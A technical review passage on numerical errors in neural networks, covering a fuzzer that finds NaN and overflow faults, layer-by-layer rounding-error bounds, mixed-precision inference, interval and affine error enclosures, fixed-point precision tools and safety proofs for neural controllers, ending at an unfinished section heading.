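The fuzzer scans an application's code for functions on the list and deals with them one at a time. It starts from a random input, runs the program as far as the unstable function and passes the values there to the assertion. If the answer is "increase" or "decrease", it has to work out how to change the program's input to get that effect. Let g(x) be the value that reaches the function when the program's input is x. The fuzzer changes x by

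Δx = s × r / g′(x),

where s is +1 for "increase" and −1 for "decrease", r is an adjustable step size, and g′(x) is the rate at which g changes with x. PyTorch and TensorFlow can compute this rate automatically.

Suppose a program multiplies its input x by 4 and takes the exponential of the result. The exponential overflows in float32 above 88.7, so any x above about 22.2 will cause an overflow. At x = 10, the exponential receives 40 and the assertion returns "increase". With r = 8, the fuzzer raises x by 2 and tries again. It also records that x must be greater than 10, and it uses such limits to narrow the search.

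When the assertion outputs "no change", the fuzzer runs the function and applies the check. If the output is fine, the prediction was wrong and the search restarts from a new random input. A false warning therefore only wastes time, but a wrong direction is more serious because it can lead the search away from a real fault.

### Faults found and missed by other tools

Sharmin and colleagues tested the fuzzer on GRIST's 79 known defects and on 15 applications from GitHub. They compared it with GRIST, RANUM and three general-purpose fuzzers for Python programs, giving every tool up to 30 minutes per program.

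| Tool | Known defects found (of 79) | Average time on these (seconds) | Faults found in 15 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft assertions | 79 | 0.65 | 13 |
| RANUM | 79 | 2.21 | 3 |
| GRIST | 78 | 44.27 | 3 |
| Atheris | 25 | 0.28 | 3 |
| PyFuzz | 24 | 5.50 | 3 |
| Hypothesis | 23 | 5.95 | 3 |

The 13 faults were in 12 of the 15 applications. The fuzzer found 12 of the faults in about a second or less each, and the other in 17 seconds. The share of applications with faults is high partly because Sharmin and colleagues searched GitHub for code containing unstable functions such as square roots, exponentials and softmax. The applications' developers had confirmed one of the 13 faults by publication.

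Nine of the 13 faults produced NaN or infinity, and one raised an error message. The other three were silent: the cosine similarity fault, a wrong result from a linear solver, and a wrong prediction by a brain-tumour detector. Atheris and PyFuzz also triggered the cosine and tumour faults, so the linear solver error is the only silent fault that no other tool found. The tool's advantage in these tests therefore came mostly from covering more functions that can return NaN or infinity.

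Each NaN or infinity proves that the program can fail, however inaccurate the assertion was, because the fuzzer ran the failing input. For a finite value, the strength of the evidence depends on the accuracy of the reference result and the choice of tolerance. In either case, an engineer still has to judge whether the program would ever receive such an input. One application clearly would, because it passed normalised pixel values to a reciprocal square root, and normalisation routinely makes some pixels negative.

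### The brain-tumour model

TumorScope is a small network that takes a brain scan and returns a number between 0 and 1, where a result above 0.5 means "tumour". Its scans come from a public collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle. This appears to be the collection that *TumorDetNet*, another paper on detecting brain tumours, describes as 155 scans with tumours and 98 without.

Sharmin and colleagues show five scans with tumours that the network scored between 0.4984 and 0.4991, and therefore classed as healthy. They report no changes to these images, so the inputs are realistic. They traced the error to the convolution layer, which applies small filters across the image. Its outputs were mostly negative or very small, and ReLU turned the negative ones into zeros. The next layer keeps the largest value in each small region, so it output zero wherever all the values were zero. This left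 the final layer with almost no information about the image.

They blamed Glorot uniform, the method used to choose the starting weights and one of the five functions they had added to the list. After they switched to another method, He normal, and retrained the network, the same five scans scored between 0.75 and 0.91.

The misclassifications are real, but there are good reasons to doubt this explanation. TumorScope uses Keras, whose *Conv2D layer* documentation says that convolution weights are set by Glorot uniform by default and that the layer's other adjustable terms, the biases, start at zero. For a layer of this shape, He normal gives starting weights about 2.5 times as large. Both methods are equally likely to draw positive and negative weights, so larger weights don't make negative outputs less likely at the start of training. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which introduced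 the He method, reports that both methods trained a 22-layer network and that the Glorot method stalled only at 30 layers. The published listing of TumorScope shows a single convolution layer.

A failed training run is a more likely cause. If the collection has 253 scans, the program trained on only about 135 of them. A second run from different random weights might have gone better with either method. The five nearly identical scores also suggest that the network's output did not depend on the images. In that case, it would have classified every scan as healthy, and a routine accuracy test would have revealed the problem. Sharmin and colleagues report the retrained network's scores only for scans with tumours, so its accuracy on healthy scans is unclear.

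Either way, this is not an arithmetic error. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* classes poor starting weights as a design flaw, separate from errors in handling numbers. Running the original network in double precision would almost certainly have given the same scores, because the computer was accurately evaluating a badly trained function.

### When the search finds nothing

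The fuzzer found no fault in three of the 15 applications. Those three may have none, or their faults may lie in functions that are not on the list or have no assertion yet. The search can also miss faults. It missed two of the 13 when Sharmin and colleagues switched off its memory of earlier inputs, and one when they cut the training data from 40,000 examples to 5,000. An assertion also gives one direction for a whole matrix, which helps little if a failure depends on how the entries relate to each other.

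Nobody knows how many silent errors the fuzzer misses. All 79 known defects produce NaN or infinity, so finding them all doesn't show how well the fuzzer finds wrong finite values. Newer tools often don't look for such values. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) reports 74 issues, 63 from a check for NaN and 11 from crashes.

Checking functions one at a time also misses errors from earlier steps, because the reference version receives the same input as the function under test. In 10⁶ + 0.03 − 10⁶, for example, a check on the subtraction would find nothing wrong, because the digits disappear in the addition before it.

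*Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (Chen, 2026) presents a tool that works without a reference version. It builds on a method that rounds results up or down at random and estimates from the spread how many digits are reliable. The tool can monitor a network during training or use and locate the operations that lose accuracy. Chen tested it on operations with deliberately inserted instabilities, which are probably easier to detect than accidental ones.

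## Bounding rounding error layer by layer

A rounding error analysis uses the list of operations in a calculation to derive an upper limit on the error they can cause together, whereas a test can reveal errors only for the inputs it runs. Beuzeville and colleagues derived such limits for layered networks. Their main theorem bounds the backward error, which for a network is the smallest relative change to the weights that would make the computed output exactly right. Apart from a term for the activation functions, the bound depends only on the number format and the width of each layer, so an engineer can work out most of it before training.

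### One layer

In a layer with n inputs x₁ to xₙ, each unit computes the dot product z of its weights a₁ to aₙ with these inputs, then applies the activation function φ to z. The derivation has four steps.

1. Rounding in the dot product has the same effect as using slightly different weights aₖ(1 + ψₖ), where |ψₖ| ≤ nu/(1 − nu).
2. The activation function adds an error of its own. The computer returns φ(z)(1 + δ) with |δ| ≤ ℓu, where ℓ depends on the function and the software. Beuzeville and colleagues found ℓ = 2 on their system for tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1.
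3. A small relative change η in z changes φ(z) by a relative amount of size κ|η|, where κ is the condition number of φ at z. A change in z of size |δ|/κ, which is at most ℓu/κ, therefore has the same effect as the error δ.
4. Every term of z contains exactly one weight, so changing z by a relative amount η is the same as changing every weight by η.

Combining the changes from steps 1 and 4 gives

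|Δaₖ| ≤ (n + ℓ/κ)u / (1 − (n + ℓ/κ)u) × |aₖ|.

When (n + ℓ/κ)u is small, the computed output is the exact output of the same layer with its weights changed by a relative amount of at most about (n + ℓ/κ)u.

For images of 28 × 28 pixels, n is 784. In float32, nu is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, so rounding in the dot product has the same effect as changing each weight by less than 0.005%. Storing the weights in bfloat16 can change them by 0.39%, about 80 times as much.

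### Many layers

The second layer receives the first layer's computed output, errors included. The four steps hold for any input, so the second layer's result is exact for the input it received and slightly different second-layer weights. That input is itself the exact output of a first layer with slightly different weights. Repeating the argument for p layers gives

ŷ = φₚ((Aₚ + ΔAₚ) … φ₁((A₁ + ΔA₁)x) …),

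where ŷ is the computed output and the change in each layer's weights obeys the one-layer bound, with that layer's own n, ℓ and κ.

The backward error bound therefore does not grow with depth. One test network in the paper has four layers with 784, 500, 500 and 500 inputs. In float32, the dot products contribute 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ to the bound in the first layer and 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ in each of the others. Depth can still increase the forward error, because later layers may magnify a small change in the weights of earlier ones.

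The changes ΔA differ for each input, so no single set of altered weights reproduces the program's behaviour on all inputs. The condition number κ also depends on the input. A bound that covers a range of inputs requires another method, such as interval enclosures.

### From n to √n

The bound n·u is a worst case. If the n rounding errors in a dot product are positive or negative at random, many of them cancel, and their sum behaves like a random walk of n steps, each of length at most u. The total error is then typically about √n·u or less.

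Beuzeville and colleagues use a precise version of this idea. For any λ > 0, the combined relative effect of n roundings is at most about λ√n·u, with probability at least

1 − 2exp(−λ²/2).

A larger λ gives a wider bound that holds with more confidence. With n = 784 and λ = 1, the bound in float32 is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 28 times smaller than the worst-case bound.

The experiments use λ = 1, but the formula guarantees nothing at this value, because it only gives a probability of at least −0.21 and probabilities are never negative. The curves for λ = 1 indicate the typical size of an error, not a limit that errors will probably stay within.

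For a whole network, the bound has to hold for every weight in every layer. The four-layer network has 897,000 weights, so the chance that the bound fails somewhere is at most 897,000 × 2exp(−λ²/2). This is below 1 only if λ is greater than about 5.4, and 99% confidence requires a λ of about 6.2. With λ at 6.2, the bound for 784 inputs is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is 4.5 times lower than the worst-case bound. For sums of fewer than about 38 terms, the worst-case bound is lower.

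If a processor kept its running sums in bfloat16, nu would be about 3.1 for 784 inputs, and the worst-case formula would give no bound. The probabilistic formula would still give one, but at 99% confidence it would allow the weights to change by about 100%, which is hardly more useful.

The probabilistic model assumes that each rounding error is zero on average, whatever the earlier errors were. Stochastic rounding satisfies this by design, because it rounds up or down at random, favouring the nearer number so that the average result is exact. Ordinary rounding to the nearest number is not random, and its errors can all go in the same direction. For example, if a program adds up 784 ones in bfloat16, the sum stops growing at 256, because 257 is halfway between two neighbouring bfloat16 numbers and rounds back to 256. The result is 67% too low, whereas the probabilistic bound for λ = 1 is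 about 13%.

Something similar happens in a real model, the small language model DistilGPT-2. In *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*, Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026) simulated reduced precision in it and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Perplexity was 62.5 at full precision. With 6 significant bits in the feed-forward layers, it rose to 137.9 under ordinary rounding but only to 72.0 under stochastic rounding. They attribute the difference to the inputs of the longest sums, which are mostly positive, so ordinary rounding errors build up in one direction.

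In the model's output layer, where the inputs are centred on zero, ordinary rounding errors tended to cancel. Stochastic rounding did much worse there because its individual errors can be twice as large. At 6 bits, its perplexity was 5,054, compared with 519 for ordinary rounding. The test covered only 1,020 predictions from one text, but it shows that the √n model's accuracy for ordinary rounding depends on the data.

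Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro also derived a bound for stochastic rounding that remains useful at lower precision. For a layer that sums 3,072 products per output, they bound the error relative to the sum of the products' absolute values. With 11 significant bits, as in float16, the worst-case bound for ordinary rounding is 350%, while their bound for stochastic rounding is 24% at 95% confidence.

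Beuzeville and colleagues give another bound, for networks whose weights behave like independent random numbers with mean zero. The dot product's contribution is then cu, which no longer grows with n. They estimate c at about 2.5, assuming that no weight is more than two standard deviations from zero. But about 5% of values in a normal distribution are farther from zero than that, which would be some 41,000 of the 897,000 weights, so 2.5 is probably too low.

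### The condition number of a network

To get from the backward error to the forward error, one needs the condition number of the whole network. If only the weights w₁ to w_N vary, the condition number for a single output y is

κ = (|w₁ ∂y/∂w₁| + … + |w_N ∂y/∂w_N|) / |y|.

Each term measures how sensitive y is to a relative change in one weight. For a network with several outputs, the condition number is the largest of these values.

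In a ReLU network whose weights and inputs are all positive, nothing cancels and κ equals the number of layers. Cancellation can make κ far larger. Karner, Kazeev and Petersen (2022), in *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation*, describe a network that sends its input along two parallel tracks and subtracts one from the other at the end. For example, in such a network with eight layers and an input of 1, the first seven layers could multiply both tracks by 10. The eighth could multiply the first track by 10.0000001 and the second by 10, then subtract the second from the first. The exact result would be 100,000,001 − 100,000,000 = 1.

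Float32 cannot represent 10.0000001 and rounds it to 10, so the program returns 0. The backward error is only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, because changing each of the 16 weights by that relative amount would bring the exact result to 0. But the condition number is about 1.6 billion, and the forward error is 100%. Higher precision does not rule out such failures. Karner and colleagues proved that a network with eight layers of 65 units and no weight larger than 10 can be 100% wrong even in arithmetic with 16 decimal digits. They designed these networks to fail, so the result does not show that training produces similar ones.

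A large condition number is not always a problem for a classifier. Relative error becomes very large whenever an output is close to zero, even if another class is far ahead. *Spec2Weights* avoids this by bounding absolute errors. Let |h| be the sizes of the values entering a layer, e the bounds on their errors, |W| and |b| the sizes of the layer's weights and biases, and γ = mu/(1 − mu), where m is the number of inputs plus one. The bounds on the errors leaving a ReLU layer are then

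e′ = |W|e + γ(|W|(|h| + e) + |b|).

The first term carries forward the errors from earlier layers, and the second adds the current layer's rounding errors. If a unit's value before ReLU is negative by at least its error bound, its output is exactly 0, so m for the next layer need not include it. After the last layer, the engineer can compare the error bounds with the winning class's lead.

### Tests on trained networks

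Beuzeville and colleagues tested their bounds on two networks trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. One was the four-layer network, which used tanh in its first three layers. The other had two convolutional layers followed by four fully connected ones. Both classified about 90% of the test images correctly.

At each stage of training, they ran ten test images through the network in float32 and compared the outputs with double-precision results. Computing the true backward error of a classifier would be as hard as finding an optimal adversarial attack, the smallest change that makes the network misclassify its input. They therefore replaced the network with a linear approximation and searched for the smallest change in the weights and input that explained the observed error. They wrote the matrix products as plain loops so the order of operations matched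 the theory.

The probabilistic bound with λ = 1 followed the errors in the fully connected network but was rather pessimistic. The bound for weights with mean zero was much closer. Tests on untrained one-layer networks suggest why. The √n bound matched the errors almost exactly when all weights and inputs were positive, but overestimated the backward errors when weights and inputs were centred on zero. In the zero-centred case, forward errors still grew with layer size because positive and negative products nearly cancelled, which raised the condition number.

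The convolutional network's backward error was about a tenth of the fully connected network's, but their forward errors were of the same order of magnitude. The convolutional network's condition number was therefore about ten times as large. Beuzeville and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers make networks more sensitive. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the networks also differ in depth and layer width.

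A lower backward error is plausible for convolutions because each output depends only on the few values its filter covers. The paper gives the number of these values, n, as 5, but its filters have 25 weights each, and the second convolutional layer sums the results for six channels. The correct n is therefore 25 for the first convolutional layer and 150 for the second, both still well below 784.

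These experiments support the theory for float32, where rounding errors are already small. Beuzeville and colleagues measured the errors in the scores before the program picks a class, so the results do not show how often rounding changes a classification.

### Saturated units

The term ℓ/κ in the one-layer bound is very large for saturated tanh units, which have large positive or negative inputs and outputs close to 1 or −1. Tanh is almost flat in this region, so its condition number is close to zero. Beuzeville and colleagues warn that low precision could quickly push all the outputs of a saturated layer to exactly 1 or −1, and they recommend higher precision there. More generally, they advise giving activation functions priority over fully connected layers when only some calculations can use higher precision.

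This advice needs care, because a large backward error does not imply a large forward error. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, bound the forward error directly. To a first approximation, the relative error in a unit's output is at most

κ × κ_dot × (nu + E) + ℓu.

Here E is the largest relative error among the unit's inputs, and κ_dot is the condition number of the dot product. κ_dot equals the sum of the products' absolute values divided by the absolute value of the products' sum. It is 1 if the products are 3 and 2.9, and 59 if they are 3 and −2.9.

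The two bounds behave in opposite ways as a tanh unit saturates. The following values are for float32 with 784 exact inputs, ℓ = 2 and no cancellation in the dot product:

| Value entering tanh | κ | Backward error bound | Forward error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 0.030 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.00091 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 0.0000036 | 3.3 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

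At 8, the output is accurate to almost the last digit. The backward error bound is large only because the function is flat there, so even a small change in the output requires a large change in the weights.

A saturated unit is vulnerable if a later layer depends on how far its output is from 1. In bfloat16, tanh rounds to 1 for every input above about 3.5. If two units receive 4 and 5, both computed outputs are 1, so a later layer that subtracts the first from the second gets 0 instead of about 0.0006. The vulnerability comes from saturation and subtraction together, and the forward bound accounts for it through κ_dot in the later layer.

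Backward analysis can also fail completely. In float32, tanh returns exactly 1 for inputs above about 9, but the true function never reaches 1. No finite change in the weights can reproduce that output, so step 3 of the derivation, which is valid only for small changes, does not apply.

Another exception is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.170 at an input of about −0.752. Its slope there is zero, so its condition number κ is zero and the backward error bound is infinite. If rounding produces a value just below the minimum, no choice of weights would give that value in exact arithmetic, though the forward error is still tiny. Beuzeville and colleagues argue that a condition number of zero causes no trouble, because the function is then constant and produces no rounding error. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro point out that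 this is true of ReLU for negative inputs but not of GELU, which is not constant around its minimum.

### Choosing where to spend precision

El Arar and colleagues use their forward bound to decide which dot products need more accurate arithmetic. Processors usually keep running sums in high precision, but lower-precision sums can be faster on general-purpose chips. Since κ × κ_dot varies widely between units, a network could compute most units in low precision and reserve accurate arithmetic for the sensitive ones.

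Their algorithm uses an 8-bit format with 4 significant bits (FP8) alongside float16. It handles each layer in three steps:

1. It computes every unit in FP8.
2. It uses these results to estimate κ × κ_dot for each unit.
3. It recomputes in float16 every unit whose estimate exceeds a chosen tolerance, then rounds the result back to FP8 for the next layer.

Computing κ_dot exactly would require a second matrix product, with the absolute values of all weights and inputs, which takes as much computation as the original. In the test networks, this product, the numerator of κ_dot, varied much less between units than the denominator |z|. The estimate κ/|z| therefore treats the numerator as a constant.

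They tested the algorithm on networks with three, five and eight layers, trained on FashionMNIST and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each test used 10,000 images. They assumed that FP8 arithmetic costs half as much as float16. If the algorithm recomputes a fraction ρ of the dot products, it then costs (0.5 + ρ) times as much as using float16 throughout, so it saves money only if ρ is below 0.5.

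With ReLU, the algorithm matched the accuracy of float16 and never recomputed more than a quarter of the dot products, so it needed at most an estimated 75% of float16's computation. This is mainly because ReLU turns negative values into zero, whatever their size, which gave between 77% and 90% of the units a condition number of zero and let them stay in FP8. Raising the tolerance cut the recomputed share from roughly 20% to 10%, but accuracy fell quickly. El arar and colleagues therefore suggest recomputing every positive dot product. That rule uses only the sign of the dot product, so most of the saving came from ReLU, and ranking the positive units by how much their terms cancel added little.

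With tanh, few units have a condition number of exactly zero, and the savings were smaller. At a tolerance of 1, the algorithm recomputed about 30% of the dot products and used an estimated 80% of the computation that float16 alone would need. Accuracy was well above that of FP8 alone but below that of float16. This rule keeps saturated units in FP8, the opposite of what Beuzeville and colleagues recommend.

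The algorithm does not guarantee a particular accuracy. The full forward bound multiplies each layer's error by the largest condition numbers of all later layers, but the algorithm ignores this factor because it is hard to compute. The FP8 estimate also occasionally gets the sign of z wrong, so a few sensitive units stay in low precision. El arar and colleagues simulated FP8 in software and calculated the savings from their model, so savings on real hardware may differ. *LAMP* extends the method to transformers, the architecture of most large language models, and chooses which dot products to recompute according to how strongly the next operation magnifies their errors.

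## Guaranteed error bounds and a safety proof for a controller

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a machine and chooses its next action. To prove that the machine stays safe, engineers need an error bound that holds for every state the controller may encounter. The backward error bounds of Beuzeville and colleagues depend on the input, so they cannot provide such a bound on their own. Other methods calculate with whole ranges of inputs. Researchers have used these methods on small networks to extend safety proofs for cars and aircraft to the arithmetic of a real chip.

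### Interval and affine enclosures

Interval analysis, which RANUM uses to look for undefined operations, can also bound rounding errors. Consider a network with one input x between 1 and 10 and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(0.9x), h₂ = ReLU(0.8x), y = h₁ − h₂.

Every value entering ReLU is positive, so ReLU changes nothing and y is 0.1x. Suppose that storing x causes an error of up to 0.01, that each neuron adds a rounding error of up to 0.001, and that the subtraction is exact. The error is then at most 0.010 in h₁ and 0.009 in h₂. Interval analysis adds these bounds to allow for errors of opposite sign, which gives a bound of 0.019 for y. But most of the error in both neurons comes from x, and the subtraction cancels most of that shared part.

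Affine arithmetic keeps track of where each error came from. It writes a quantity as a central value plus multiples of noise symbols, which stand for unknown numbers between −1 and 1. With ε₁ for the error in x, and ε₂ and ε₃ for the rounding in the two neurons, the errors are:

- in h₁: 0.009ε₁ + 0.001ε₂
- in h₂: 0.008ε₁ + 0.001ε₃
- in y: 0.001ε₁ + 0.001ε₂ − 0.001ε₃

The error in y is therefore at most 0.003, which is the true worst case. Affine arithmetic also gives the exact range of y, from 0.1 to 1, whereas interval arithmetic gives −7.1 to 8.2.

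ReLU complicates this when its input can be either negative or positive, because no single affine form can follow the bend at zero. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses the standard solution, which encloses the bend between two parallel lines. For an input between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75, and a new noise symbol represents the position between the lines. Each such neuron makes the final bound looser. Rounding to an integer is easier to include, because it moves a value by at most half a unit, so it adds a noise symbol with coefficient 0.5.

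Debbas and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For the two smallest input ranges, the more precise version of their method gave error bounds that were on average 70–85% narrower than those from an earlier tool's symbolic analysis. For larger ranges, the earlier tool's bounds were narrower.

### Finding a sufficient precision for a classifier

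*A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (Lauter and Volkova, 2020) presents an early tool for trained networks. For every value in the calculation, the tool stores a range, a bound on the absolute error and a bound on the relative error. It needs both error bounds because either can become infinite. For example, the relative bound becomes infinite when two numbers may cancel completely.

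Lauter and Volkova describe this as a form of affine arithmetic, but the tool keeps only the total error of each value, not the separate sources of that error. In the two-neuron example, it would therefore add the errors, as interval analysis does. It detects shared errors only between exact copies of a value, using an identification number assigned to each value. Subtracting a value from its own copy thus gives zero with no error.

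For classifiers, they worked backwards from the final decision. If no score has an absolute error above e, softmax turns this into a relative error of at most about 5.5e in each probability. Suppose the winning class always has a probability of at least 60%, and the runner-up therefore at most 40%. By their calculation, the probabilities can then have a relative error of up to 9.1% without changing the winner, so the scores can be off by up to 0.0165. This limit is cautious. A program that picks the class directly from the scores could tolerate errors of about 0.2, because probabilities of 60% and 40% correspond to scores that differ by 0.41.

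The analysis found that 8 significant bits were enough for a handwritten-digit classifier and for MobileNet, an image classifier with 28 convolutional layers and 1,000 classes. MobileNet only just passed, with a relative error bound of 9.0%. The guarantee covers only images for which the network gives the winning class at least 60% confidence, and the tool does not establish that this condition holds. The analysis took 4.2 hours per class for MobileNet, so all 1,000 classes would take about 175 days on one laptop.

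### Searching for the largest error

Interval bounds can become too wide to be useful within a few layers. In *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks*, Šíma and Vidnerová studied a digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 2,000 and 1,000 units, and ten output scores. They rounded its weights to 16 bits, treated the rest of the arithmetic as exact, and measured the total error as the sum of the absolute errors in the ten scores. The widest interval for the error of a single unit was about ±0.016 in the first layer, ±2.7 in the second and ±85 in the third. The intervals for the ten scores allow a total error of at least 580, but the largest total error on any of the 70,000 MNIST images was 0.033.

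Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient method can work for every network unless P = NP. The proof uses a logic puzzle made of groups of three variables, in which exactly one variable in each group must be true. For each group, three neurons together compute

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) + ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum reaches its maximum of 1 only when one variable is 1 and the other two are 0. The whole network therefore reaches its highest conceivable output only if the puzzle has a solution. Rounding the output weights to zero makes the rounding error equal to the original output, so a method for finding the largest error would also solve the puzzle.

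Šíma and Vidnerová therefore developed AppMax, which searches only around known data:

1. It runs an image through the original and the rounded network and records which ReLU units are active. It also records the sign of each difference between their scores.
2. While this pattern stays the same, the total error is a linear function of the pixel values. The inputs that share the pattern form a region with flat faces around the image.
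3. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear function within such a region, finds the largest error there.
4. AppMax repeats this for many images and takes the largest result.

Using all 70,000 images, AppMax found a maximum error of 0.099 for this network, three times the largest error on the images themselves. For a convolutional network, the two values were much closer, at 0.0148 and 0.0135. That network has far more units, so its regions are smaller and the search stays closer to each image.

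The following results are for the first network with shorter weights, using a sample of 10,000 images for the errors:

| Bits per weight | Test accuracy | Largest error on the images | Largest error found by AppMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.30% | 0.025 | 0.093 |
| 12 | 98.30% | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 98.30% | 8.2 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 98.30% | 40.4 | 85.6 |
| 4 | 24.85% | 301 | 479 |

When the bit width fell from 16 to 6, the largest error on the images grew more than 1,600-fold while accuracy stayed the same, so an accuracy test would have missed the change. AppMax's maximum error was between 1.6 and 3.8 times the largest error on the images.

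Šíma and Vidnerová write that AppMax improves the "error guarantees". But these guarantees apply only within the regions searched, and larger errors may occur elsewhere. AppMax therefore gives only a lower limit on the maximum error over the whole input range, and a safety proof needs an upper limit. At 16 bits, the true maximum for the first network could be anywhere between 0.099 and several hundred.

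A version of AppMax for classification looks for inputs that the rounded network assigns to a different class than the original network does. Even with 16-bit weights, it found such inputs in the regions around 91% of 5,000 images. But these inputs were ties on average, with both classes at 28% in both networks. They lie on the boundary between two classes, and every classifier has such inputs. The changes were much larger with 4-bit weights, where the original network gave the right class 57% and the wrong one 16% on average, while the rounded network gave them 8% and 44%.

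The search is also slow, taking about 8 seconds per image for the first network and 250 seconds for the convolutional one. At the slower rate, 70,000 images require about 200 days of processor time, which the researchers spread over tens of processors.

### Choosing enough bits to meet an error target

Many small controllers run on chips that have no floating-point hardware. They use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer with the binary point in a fixed position. A number with b bits after the point has an error of at most 2⁻ᵇ if the chip cuts off the remaining digits. The number of bits before the point limits how large the number can be. Before the program runs, a designer has to choose enough bits before the point to prevent overflow and enough after it to keep the error small.

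Lohar (2023), in *Expanding the Horizons of Finite-Precision Analysis*, presents Aster, a tool that makes these choices for ReLU networks. The user gives it the trained network, the input ranges and the largest acceptable output error. Aster then works in three steps:

1. It uses interval analysis to find the range of every value, which determines the number of bits before the point.
2. An optimisation program chooses the bits after the point so that the total cost in bits is as low as possible and the output error stays within the target.
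3. It adds a few bits inside each dot product, so that the whole sum has no more error than a single rounding would cause.

In step 2, the error bound for layer i is

eᵢ = sᵢeᵢ₋₁ + 2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ,

where eᵢ₋₁ is the error bound of the previous layer, and a and b are the numbers of bits after the point in the dot product and in the sum with the bias. The factor sᵢ is the most by which the layer can magnify an incoming error. To find it, Aster adds up the absolute weights of each neuron and takes the largest total.

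Lohar illustrates the method with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The output weights are 0.1 and 0.2, so s is 0.3 for the output layer. The inputs are exact and the target error is 0.1. With 5 bits after the point everywhere, the hidden layer's error is at most 0.0625 and the output error is at most 0.3 × 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.081. If the hidden layer uses 4 bits instead, the output error is at most 0.1, which still meets the target. The thesis uses 0.35 instead of 0.3, apparently because it takes the first layer's weights by mistake. This is harmless in this example because it only makes the bound looser.

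For the first layer, the formula in the thesis adds the input error without multiplying it by the layer's weights, so the bound is too low if those weights magnify the error. The effect would usually be small, because the tests used inputs with 20 or 32 bits after the binary point.

The optimisation program's own rounding also matters. Lohar found that two widely used commercial solvers tolerate errors of up to 10⁻⁶, which is too coarse when a single 32-bit rounding error is about 10⁻⁹. Aster uses a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵.

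Lohar tested Aster on 18 controllers with between 60 and 44,545 parameters, including models for pendulums, cars, drones and aircraft. Aster met an error target of 0.001 for 15 of them and a target of 0.00001 for 14. It took 3.8 hours on the largest. For a car controller with 500 hidden neurons, Aster took 50 seconds, while Daisy, a general tool for choosing precision, took more than 2.7 hours. The program Aster generated ran in 27 clock cycles, compared with 178 for Daisy's.

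Aster failed on three controllers for both targets because their interval ranges reached about a billion, even though two of them have fewer than 3,000 parameters. One of the three was a network for aircraft collision avoidance. When Lohar narrowed the range of one of its inputs from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129], Aster found a solution in 16 seconds.

The controllers came without error targets, so Lohar chose values that seemed reasonable for such devices. An engineer can't tell whether an error of 0.001 is safe without also knowing how the machine responds to it.

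### A safety proof that allows for errors

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, obtain the error target from a safety proof. They extend VerSAILLE, an earlier method that proves the safety of a neural controller for unlimited time but assumes exact arithmetic. The method requires:

- a model of the plant, meaning the machine and its surroundings, as differential equations with a maximum time T between control actions
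- a written safety condition, such as "the distance to the wall is never negative"
- a control envelope, which is a rule stating the permitted actions in each state
- a proof that the plant stays safe if every action follows the rule

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every permitted control cycle. By induction, it remains true forever. Verifying a network therefore only requires checking that its output is a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. Unlike a simulation, which can cover only a limited time, this check covers any number of cycles.

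Teuber and colleagues illustrate the effect of errors with a robot at distance p from a wall. It moves towards the wall at speed v, which it can change every T seconds. One rule permits any speed from 0 up to the robot's maximum, provided that Tv ≤ p. In exact arithmetic, the robot never hits the wall under this rule. But when it is touching the wall, only a speed of 0 is safe, and any positive error causes a collision. The rule has to let the robot reverse, because even if it stops earlier, errors can still move it forwards a little in every cycle.

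They describe this as a game between two players. Demon chooses the control actions and tries to keep the plant safe, while Angel chooses the errors and the behaviour of the surroundings. A control envelope is robust if Demon can always win. This is guaranteed when, for every state that satisfies the invariant and every sensor error, at least one permitted action remains permitted after any output error. If an envelope is not robust, no controller can pass the check against it, however accurate its arithmetic.

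For a particular network f, the action is already fixed, so the check has to show that this action remains permitted. In the robot example with output errors of up to δ, the condition is

p − T(f(p) + ε) ≥ 0 for every p ≥ 0 and every ε between −δ and δ.

Rounding enters the proof only through the extra variable ε, so existing verification tools for exact arithmetic can check the condition without modelling each rounded operation. A separate tool then selects a number format that keeps the rounding error below δ.

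Teuber and colleagues try this on a simple formula instead of a network. With T = 1, the robot's speed is M − 100/(p + 10). If M = 10, the speed at the wall is 0, which leaves no room for error. If M = 9.5, it is −0.5, so the robot backs away. They prove that the formula with M = 9.5 tolerates errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the speed. For example, if the robot is at the wall but the sensor reads 0.25, the formula gives a speed of −0.256. Adding the worst speed error of 0.25 raises this to −0.006, so the robot still does not move towards the wall.

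A 32-bit fixed-point version of the formula has an error of at most 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ and takes 68 clock cycles. The proof holds for errors up to 0.25, so Daisy could reduce all the numbers to at most 17 bits, which cut the time to 30 cycles.

### Cruise control and collision avoidance

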